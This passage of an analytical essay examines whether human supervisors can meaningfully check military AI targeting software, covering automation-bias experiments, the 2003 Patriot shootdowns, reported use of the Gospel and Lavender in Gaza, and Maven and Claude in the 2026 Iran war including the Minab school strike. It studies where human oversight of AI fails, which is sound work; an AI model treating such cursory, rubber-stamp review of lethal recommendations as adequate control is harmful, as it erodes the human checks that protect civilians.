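The declaration's concern about automation bias bears on premise 3. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite it. An officer makes an error of commission if she approves a strike because the software outlined a building, although the video shows children's clothes drying on the roof. She makes an error of omission if she lets an attack go ahead because the software raised no alarm.

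Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An officer who once saw the software label a bakery as a barracks may reject its next ten target nominations, even if nine of them are sound. The same officer can also trust the software too much during the same shift, so reducing one tendency does not necessarily reduce the other.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to check

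Suppose the software nominates 80 buildings a day. If one nomination in ten is wrong, the officer sees eight mistakes a day and has good reason to stay suspicious. If one in a thousand is wrong, she sees a mistake about every 12 days, after approving roughly a thousand sound nominations and learning that checking almost never finds anything.

Psychologists call slack supervision of automation complacency. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A less accurate machine isn't necessarily safer, because it gives people more chances to go wrong, even if they catch a larger share of its mistakes. But an armed force can't assume that officers will supervise an improved system as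 well as they supervised a poor prototype.

Attention also fades when little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Checking a reliable system is similar work, because its mistakes are rare and look much like its correct outputs.

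### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 fighter over Iraq and killed its pilot.

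*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the two accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friends from enemies. It describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The units' established practice of using the automated settings by default made it worse.

Premise 3 is supposed to cover situations like the Tornado's. The Patriot crew could have held their fire, but they launched because they believed the system's classification. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The Tornado also did not reply when the system queried it electronically.

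It is therefore hard to say how much of this was automation bias, which implies that the crew neglected evidence that the machine was wrong. They had very little such evidence, so a more sceptical crew might still have fired. The crew needed information from another source, such as a reliable air-traffic picture, at least as much as they needed more scepticism.

Kahn and colleagues use Iran Air 655 as the opposite example, in which the crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct machine. "Rejected" is a strong word, since the crew misread changing numbers on a console. Still, the Vincennes and Patriot cases together show that ordering crews to trust the machine more, or less, can't be the whole remedy, because either order would have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

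### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment to measure how often people follow bad advice, since accidents don't show this. They tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture.

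Participants gave their own answer first. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better judgement among people who know a lot.

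The rates understate how often people switched when the advice disagreed with them, because random advice contradicts only about half of first answers. If hardly anyone switched after the advice agreed with them, people switched in roughly 40% to 50% of disagreements, and the most knowledgeable did so in about a third.

It is unclear whether that is too often. In practice, without time pressure, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an algorithm she has heard is well tested. A person who rarely switches may be ignoring good advice, so the fall to 16% doesn't by itself show better judgement.

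More convincingly, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped them judge when to follow the machine's advice.

The task somewhat resembles real military work, since junior staff do identify aircraft. But the participants were members of the public looking at single pictures, no lives were at stake, and half the advice was wrong. No armed force would knowingly field a system that inaccurate, and officers might treat a better one quite differently.

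### Cadets do better, for reasons that are unclear

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

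When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%. These estimates are considerably uncertain, but their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, since the cadets' runs from 4.4% to 12.1% and the public's starts at 15%. This is the most encouraging result for premise 3, because the cadets, the group most like future commanders, were less than half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice.

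Both rates probably understate how persuasive the advice was. They appear to cover all the rounds with wrong advice, including those in which the participant was already wrong and had no right answer to give up. If people were as accurate in these rounds as during practice (77% for cadets, 52% for the public), the cadets abandoned about 11% of their right answers, still a much smaller share than the public's 35% or so.

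The study also reports algorithm aversion of about 45% in both groups, but this figure is doubtful. It should count only people who rejected correct advice that contradicted their answer. The number of rounds in the calculation equals the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the figure probably includes many people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they can't prove it. Their own results cast some doubt on this, because neither knowledge of AI nor skill in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice once they accounted for which group a person belonged to. Something else about the cadets may matter, such as motivation, selection or a habit of sticking to decisions. Timing may also matter, because the public took the test three years before the cadets,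 when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

The cadets were more cautious about AI in general than the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned toward agreeing. But the cadets were working at a computer and weren't exhausted, afraid or hearing calls for air support, so the experiment tests whether educated young soldiers are gullible under good conditions.

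### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a more upsetting task and evidence that was harder to check. The 135 participants acted as drone operators and saw a reminder that their errors could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, eight grey images appeared for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally.

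A humanlike robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, then agreed or disagreed with each participant's choice. It had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Its responses were actually random. Participants then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision about killing in 61.9%. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. These figures imply that they reversed about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones, so they were somewhat selective. They were also less willing to reverse an answer of "ally" than one of "enemy", which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

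Participants ended up with the right answer in about 34% of rounds when the robot was wrong, and with the wrong answer in about 9% of rounds when it was right. Overall, they made mistakes in about 37% of rounds, compared with the 28% they would have made without listening to the robot's worthless advice.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task isn't a model of real targeting. An officer can usually look at the image again, whereas these participants had only a fading memory of it and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments that reveal the answer after each decision, and in such experiments people trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. Approving a distant strike falls between these two situations, because the officer may have good images but may not learn of a mistake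 until months later, if at all.

### Software as a teammate

People may defer to software partly because they treat it as a person. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, draws on a psychological theory that gives three causes for this habit. People know far more about humans than about machines, so they explain a machine's behaviour in human terms. They do so more when they badly need to predict that behaviour and when they lack company. All three causes apply to a soldier who depends on an opaque system in an isolated post.

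Johnson expects such a soldier to mistake the machine's speed and accuracy on a narrow task for tactical competence. She might then work less hard because a teammate seems to be handling the job, which psychologists call social loafing. She may also feel less responsible for the result and blame the machine if something goes wrong. This matters for premise 3 because a person who feels the decision is partly someone else's has less reason to check it.

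The robot experiments support part of this argument. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often. But its physical presence made no difference, and in a further experiment participants trusted the most humanlike version only modestly more than the least humanlike. Apparent competence seems to matter more than humanlike appearance, so an armed force wouldn't solve the problem by giving its software a plain map display and no voice.

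Johnson acknowledges that the evidence that this habit leads to riskier behaviour and accidents is anecdotal. He doesn't want to ban humanlike design, which can also help people cooperate with a system. His proposals include monitoring, education about the risks, rules for interfaces and exercises with the machines.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, people who received ethical advice from a robot about military decisions were openly sceptical. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and none mentioned following the robot blindly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who follow advice seldom describe themselves as doing so blindly, and Kovite's examples showed how poorly people know the causes of their own choices. People may also resist a machine on moral questions but defer to it on factual ones. An officer could then make her own moral judgment and still approve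 a strike on the wrong building because she believed the machine's label.

### Different reasoning, and skills that fade

Elke Schwarz, the political theorist who criticised Heller with Neil Renic, thinks there is a more basic problem than misplaced trust. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she argues that people and machines reason so differently that a person working inside such a system can't properly judge what it does. The paper is about autonomous weapons, but it includes systems that suggest a target for a person to approve with a click.

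She argues that people who work with a fast system tend to fall back on fast thinking, in which they suppress doubts and overlook missing evidence. They may also not know how the system reaches its answers. Her example is image software that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The software could be right about hundreds of photographs for a reason that no person would accept. An officer who sees only a correct-looking label cannot guess when such a shortcut will fail.

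Schwarz compares a program's output with an order from a commander. A subordinate knows something of her commander's training, preferences and prejudices, and can use this to decide when to object. She doesn't know a program in this way. She could learn by working with it for a long time, but engineers keep updating the software, so what she has learned may no longer apply. Machines also work much faster than people deliberate, which makes it even harder to decide when to object.

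The argument explains well why checking is hard, but it is less convincing as proof that meaningful control is impossible. The cadets usually held on to their right answers, although Schwarz says that the imbalance between people and AI systems invariably favours the machine's decision. In the wolf example, the researchers built the flaw in on purpose to test whether showing people what the software had relied on would help them notice it, and it did.

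In the longer term, she worries that people who leave hard moral decisions to software will become worse at making them. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach officers at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, develop this idea of "moral deskilling" in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They draw on Aristotle, who thought that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it, and argue that a staff can lose judgement by repeatedly deferring to AI, even if the AI makes better decisions than the staff would. They would still consider it imprudent for officers to ignore useful tools.

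Neither work measures this loss of skill. It is plausible, because people generally get worse at what they stop practising, but nobody knows how quickly it would happen to targeting staff or how much training would prevent it. Hour-long experiments would not detect it. An officer who has spent ten years choosing targets without software still has those skills when she starts using it, but her successor may never acquire them.

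### What a supervisor adds and what she costs

In a hypothetical example of how these habits affect supervision, software nominates 100 targets, 10 of which are wrong. A supervisor catches 30% of the wrong targets and rejects 5% of the right ones.

The person supervising the software stops three of the ten wrongful strikes and lets seven through. She also rejects an average of 4.5 of the 90 lawful targets, which brings the total to 11.5 errors. Without supervision, there would have been 10 errors.

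A supervisor lowers the total number of errors only if $mc > (1-m)f$, where $m$ is the machine's error rate, $c$ is the share of its errors she catches, and $f$ is the share of its correct outputs she wrongly rejects. Here the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.045, so she adds more errors than she removes. Automation bias makes the condition harder to meet by lowering $c$, and algorithm aversion does so by raising $f$.

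But the two kinds of error aren't equally serious. Suppose a wrongful strike is five times as bad as a lost target. Then the harm is $10 \times 5 = 50$ without supervision and $7 \times 5 + 4.5 = 39.5$ with it, so the same supervisor now reduces the total harm. At these rates, she does so whenever a wrongful strike is more than one and a half times as bad as a lost target.

The weight given to a wrongful strike matters more as the machine improves. If only one nomination in 100 is wrong and the supervisor's habits stay the same, she prevents 0.3 wrongful strikes per 100 nominations and rejects about five lawful targets. For her review to do more good than harm, a wrongful strike would have to count as more than 16.5 times as bad as rejecting a lawful target. Many people would accept that, but a commander under pressure to hit more targets might not. If complacency makes her catch fewer errors,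 that ratio rises further.

The illustrative catch rate is plausible, since participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study caught about a third of the robot's errors. But the rate isn't fixed. A supervisor who can see something the software can't, such as a bus stopping outside the building, might catch nearly every mistake of that kind.

### When the supervisor is the weaker judge

The broadest evidence on whether people improve a machine's decisions comes from outside the armed forces. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the officer does.

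Hedges' $g$ expresses the gap between two averages in units of the spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people without it, by a $g$ of 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

The larger number gives the combined claim some support. An officer who would otherwise work without software will probably do better with it, which is premise 2. The smaller number is a problem for premise 3, because it means that the officer and the software together often do worse than the better of the two would alone.

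Whether combining people with AI helped depended largely on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

In one set of experiments, people who classified pictures of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%, less than the AI alone. If their mistakes on the reviews had been independent, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time. The people had useful knowledge but didn't know when to use it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that someone who is worse at a task is usually also worse at telling when to overrule a better judge.

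This adds to the tension between premises 1 and 3, which is that the supervisor has the same failings the software was supposed to correct. The case for decision support is strongest where tired, frightened or biased people judge worse than software, but that is also where a human veto is most likely to make decisions less accurate.

These findings are compatible because a supervisor can perform worse overall and still be better at spotting one dangerous kind of mistake. The experiments mostly counted all errors equally, so an officer who rejects too many command posts as targets but reliably notices hospitals would score poorly in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, even though she might be the right person to supervise the machine.

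Few of these experiments resemble combat, their results vary greatly, and the AI systems they tested are now old. An update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses AI agents to find and analyse new studies with little human involvement. It puts the loss against the better partner at 0.35, so newer studies don't suggest that the problem is going away, although people should check the agents' work before relying on the exact figure.

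### Training, displayed uncertainty and judging first

Defenders of premise 3 can reply that armed forces could raise these catch rates. Training is the most popular remedy, and the cadets' results are the best evidence for it. Evidence would be stronger if some cadets were assigned to the training and others to none, and the two groups were then compared. The Patriot crew's experience suggests that practice at recognising threats doesn't teach people to recognise false alarms, so trainees would need to see the system make mistakes, be told the right answer each time and repeat the exercise after major updates.

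Another proposal is to show officers how uncertain the software is, so that they might check a building labelled "60% likely" more carefully than one labelled "97% likely". Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, and neither did explanations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that explanations that are simplistic or demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review favours designs that make users check the output independently.

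The cadets did respond to a cruder signal, which was how much testing an adviser was said to have had. They switched nearly twice as often when they heard that it had been tested extensively as when they heard that testing was still going on. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate. The cadets couldn't have known that, and it was reasonable for them to believe the description. But their reliance on it means that such officers will be misled if a label exaggerates the testing, even though an honest label will help them.

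The remaining remedy is to make the officer record her own judgement before she sees the recommendation. This gives her something to compare with the software's answer, and investigators can later see whether she changed her mind. But she may still defer to the software. Participants in all three identification experiments judged first, and those in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments still usually changed their answers when the robot disagreed. None of the three experiments compared judging first with seeing the advice first, so they can't show how much judging first helped.

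Judging first probably works best when the officer has evidence she can return to. The difference between the two results is consistent with this, since the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the drone operators had only their memory. Judging first also takes time, because the officer has to study the building before the software can save her any effort. A force that bought the software for speed therefore has a reason to drop the step.

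## Speed and volume: the record in Gaza and Iran

Premise 4 of the combined claim is that decision support keeps correcting errors, and people keep control, at the speed and volume of real operations. Israel has used targeting software on a large scale in Gaza since 2023, and the United States did so against Iran in 2026. Neither government has released many records, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

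### The tempo argument

Suppose a missile launcher comes out of a tunnel, fires, and is back under cover within 15 minutes. An army that needs 20 minutes to find, check and approve the target will never hit it. If its enemy needs only ten, the enemy will destroy the army's launchers and keep its own, so the slower army has to speed up or lose. Both sides might prefer to take more care, but neither can safely do so unless the other does too. This tempo argument explains why armies that value human review may still shorten it.

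Software adds to the pressure because it speeds up everything except the review. If staff need 230 minutes to gather data on a target and ten minutes to review it, the review takes 4% of the total time. If software gathers the data in two minutes, the same review takes 83%, and a commander can save little more time without shortening it.

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to attacking it a kill chain. "Shortening kill chains is universally good," said Brigadier General John Cogbill of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that targeting practices built for fighting insurgents would be much use in a war with an enemy like China, where the pace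 and scale would be so different.

The argument is weaker for buildings, because they don't move. An attacker may want to hit hundreds of them in the first hours of a war, before the enemy can disperse or fire back, but staff can check the targets in the weeks beforehand. The argument is also weaker when one side is much stronger, as in Gaza, where Israel did not have to keep up with a faster targeting staff at Hamas.

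Some targets force a hurried choice that no calculation can settle. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, describes an enemy commander in a compound near a site of great cultural importance. He is responsible for scores of deaths, and a strike on him would be lawful, but he is in secret talks about a ceasefire. He is about to leave for an unknown place. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Software might find the commander sooner and give both advisers longer to think, but it might also nominate so many other targets that neither has time to consider him.

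Governments have made speed part of their plans. In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon promised an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back", KJZZ reports. The strategy includes a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks, according to Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news agency.

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's latest plans over human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. All these plans are statements of intent and don't show what either country's forces can do now, or how long an officer will have to review a target.

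### Seventy-two seconds

The most quoted figures on targeting speed come from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed people involved and watched one of the exercises. She reports that a cell of about 20 people matched a far larger one from 2003, and that Army leaders hope Maven will let units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, each decision being to choose or dismiss a target.

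If the same 20 people made all 1,000 decisions, each person would make 50 an hour, and the time for each decision would be

$$\frac{20 \times 3600}{1000} = 72 \text{ seconds}.$$

Defense News' *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024) combined the two figures, describing the goal as a team of 20 or fewer that could "identify and strike" 1,000 targets an hour. Probasco doesn't combine them. The Army Times headline, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, used the milder "probe" instead of "hit".

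By April 2026, the figure had become an aim of 1,000 strikes in one hour in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026). This wording counts even a decision to leave a building alone as a strike. The Corps did hold a "1,000 Decisions an hour" exercise in June 2023, but the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes its purpose as making sure the Corps's data was ready.

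The 72-second figure is calculated from a hoped-for rate, and nobody has reported a team working that fast in a war. It still shows how little attention each target would get. The 72 seconds covers everyone's work on a target, so if an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all had to look at it, they would get 24 seconds each.

The team need not spread its time evenly, though. Suppose it dismisses 900 of the 1,000 candidates after 20 seconds each. That takes 18,000 of its 72,000 working seconds and leaves nine minutes for each of the remaining 100, close to the ten minutes the officer had on the test range. Whether 1,000 decisions an hour leaves enough time for judgement therefore depends on how many of them end in an attack, and the Army's stated goal doesn't include that number.

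### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

Almost everything known about how Israeli officers used targeting software from day to day comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist at +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. His November 2023 investigation, *A mass assassination factory*, described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In April 2024 he reported on Lavender, which rates people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war described it to him, and he shared their accounts with the Guardian.

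The Israeli military said in November 2023 that its Gospel system helped it produce targets at a fast pace. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet earlier that year that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in Israel's 11-day war there in 2021, the machine produced 100 a day, and Israel attacked half of them. In the war that began in October 2023, the military reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 430 a day. It did not publish how many of them the Gospel nominated.

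The reports about Lavender are more serious. According to Abraham's sources, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One officer called himself a "stamp of approval". Another program signalled when a marked man had entered his family's home, where the military often bombed him. The sources said commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant.

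Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was correct for about 90% of them. About two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to rely on its lists. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Nobody has published how many of the people on the list Israel attacked, so we can't estimate wrongful deaths from this figure. The 90% is also uncertain, since the staff presumably used much of the same intelligence as the software.

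Checking that a target is male catches only mistakes where the target is a woman, such as a sister using a phone that a militant passed on to her. It doesn't catch cases where a male civil defence worker, or a man with the same name as a militant, is misidentified. If the accounts are right, these officers probably caught almost none of the mistakes involving male targets, and their approval provided little meaningful control.

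The military could have reviewed each target for longer, however. Ten minutes for each of the 37,000 would have come to about 6,200 hours. Twenty officers working eight-hour shifts could have done that in less than six weeks, and the war lasted far longer. They would have had to look again just before each attack, since people move, but an army that mobilised hundreds of thousands of reservists could have found more than 20 reviewers. On this account, its commanders decided against much closer scrutiny that would have caused only a fairly small delay.

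One officer told Abraham that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This is a version of the case for correction, and it is close to Heller's example of the soldier with the toy guns. But the officer added that the machine had done it coldly, which made it easier. Renic and Schwarz warn about this kind of calm. The software may have removed some grief and anger from the choice of names, but people set the policy on how many civilians officers could kill along with each named person.

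The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must independently examine each target to check that it meets the legal definition and the military's own rules. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

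Part of the disagreement may be about wording, because a score that a database produces by combining sources can serve as a prediction. In a February 2023 talk reported by the Guardian, an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine-learning tool that started from known members of a group and ranked other people by their resemblance to those members. He also said that people made the decisions. The tool may not have been Lavender, but the talk makes the broad denial hard to accept.

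The disagreement over review times is factual. An army can require analysts to examine each target and still have units that habitually spend 20 seconds on each one. The accounts of six officers with direct experience are good evidence that this happened in some units in the early weeks, but they can't establish how common it was. Logs of who approved what, and when, could settle the disagreement, but Israel has not released any. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also says that the organisation has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, only some of which use AI.

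### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a number CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The tenfold increase is hard to reconcile with the doubling, because the United States carried out the 2003 assault without Maven. Maven may have done more to reduce the number of people needed to plan an attack of this size than to make one possible.

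Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's work at a Palantir conference in March. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the system combined intelligence, matched units to targets and proposed how to attack, including the direction of approach. Stanley's account is public and first-hand, but he gave it at an event held by Maven's manufacturer.

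The language model's role is less certain. Maven included Anthropic's Claude. Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Olson (2026) in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on earlier reports, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

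Nobody has shown that these 1,000 targets are the same as the 1,000 struck, so the matching figures don't establish that officers rejected nothing. One number may have turned into the other as outlets repeated it. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reports that the military has confirmed only that it uses "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds.

The official account of human review gives little detail. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper wrote in a March statement quoted at the start of *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). He added that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He did not say how long people take to make those final decisions, what they see or how often they say no.

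War on the Rocks divides the day by the number of strikes and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That is the average gap between strikes, not the time anyone spent on one. If 100 people were preparing targets in parallel, each could spend almost two and a half hours on a target. A single general who had to approve every strike personally would have had an average of at most 86 seconds for each, even if he worked all 24 hours.

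Staff had also done some of the work before the war. By 5 March American forces had hit a little over 2,000 targets, so after the first day the rate fell to roughly 200 a day. That pattern suggests that staff prepared a target list in advance, which can give them time to deliberate. But officials told Bloomberg that preparing proposed target lists could once take staff hours, and that Maven helped them condense much of the work into minutes before this attack, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

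Although an officer can reject a single nomination, the commander-in-chief could not quickly withdraw a tool his forces had come to depend on during the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over contract safeguards. Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Olson writes that the model was so deeply embedded in Pentagon systems that removing it would take months, and Central Command used it anyway. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon then turned to OpenAI.

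### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Trump blamed Iran. The research group Bellingcat then authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have these missiles. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). Four months after the attack, the administration had not directly accepted blame, AP (2026) reported.

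Counts of the dead differ:

- In March, Michigan Public reported at least 165 civilians killed, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) gave Iran's figure of at least 168, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave at least 175.
- In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*.
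- In June, Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all.
- In October, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gave more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

The later sources nearly agree on the number of children and disagree mainly about the adults.

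The building had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that workers added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017, according to an analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, the Los Angeles Times reports. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

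The first accounts blamed people and old data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported this in March, citing unnamed sources. In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account from officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal investigation, who said the causes included overreliance on AI, old intelligence, haste and staff cuts. Zee News relays that some people at Central Command had expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and propose ways to attack that endanger them less, and no one from those teams reviewed the site.

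These officials describe people who left a check to the software. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or selected the target itself, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, and Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data. Nobody has shown that Claude had anything to do with the site either, and the mistaken label was several years older than the model.

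Even the narrower claim about overreliance comes from unnamed people describing an unpublished report. If they are right, the staff showed a form of automation bias by treating the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound.

It is hard to say how much the speed mattered. Officials said the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That order came from Washington and was not a response to faster Iranian decisions. But the school had been there for about a decade, and staff had looked at the building repeatedly in peacetime. More time in February would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent image or search the other tool.

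Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the Minab strike with the Kunduz hospital strike and the Kabul drone strike, and calls Minab a preventable tragedy "with an AI twist". The Kunduz comparison is close because, before both strikes, the military failed to connect facts it already had.

Advocates of decision support can also draw on this, since such software should be good at connecting scattered facts. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. That is little evidence for judging them, but a program that compared the database with the 2019 remark would have addressed the actual cause.

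Automating the check doesn't settle who is responsible for it. In September a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack. The finding is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. The legal test is what the attackers could feasibly have done to verify the target, and assuming that software would notice a mistake seems unlikely to count as verification.

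### Where the saved time goes

The best reply to the tempo argument is that commanders choose the pace. In the earlier example, software cut the work on a target from 240 minutes to 12. The commander could lengthen the review from ten minutes to an hour and still finish almost three hours sooner than without the software. Andrew Moore, Central Command's first AI adviser, has said that AI's speed should create more room for human judgement rather than replace it, according to Young Journalists Club.

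Moore also gave an example of how the extra time can be wasted. Someone suspects that a black pickup truck near a house has a military purpose and asks the system for supporting evidence. Within seconds it returns 15,000 items that seem to confirm the suspicion, but the house may still be the wrong one. Spending an afternoon reading the items would not help much, because they may repeat a few original reports and the user never asked for contrary evidence.

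An article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI to test each target recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria before a commander sees it. The article acknowledges that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, a problem that affects all such schemes. A force would then make better decisions, but no faster than before. That would be good for the people in the targeted buildings, but it isn't what armed forces say they want from AI.

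There is some evidence that forces using fast systems can slow down for hard cases. In its exercises, the XVIII Airborne Corps put sensitive targets through a separate approval process, which it completed within two hours. Two hours is 100 times as long as 72 seconds. But a separate process helps only if someone recognises that a case is hard, and Minab looked like an ordinary military site in the database.

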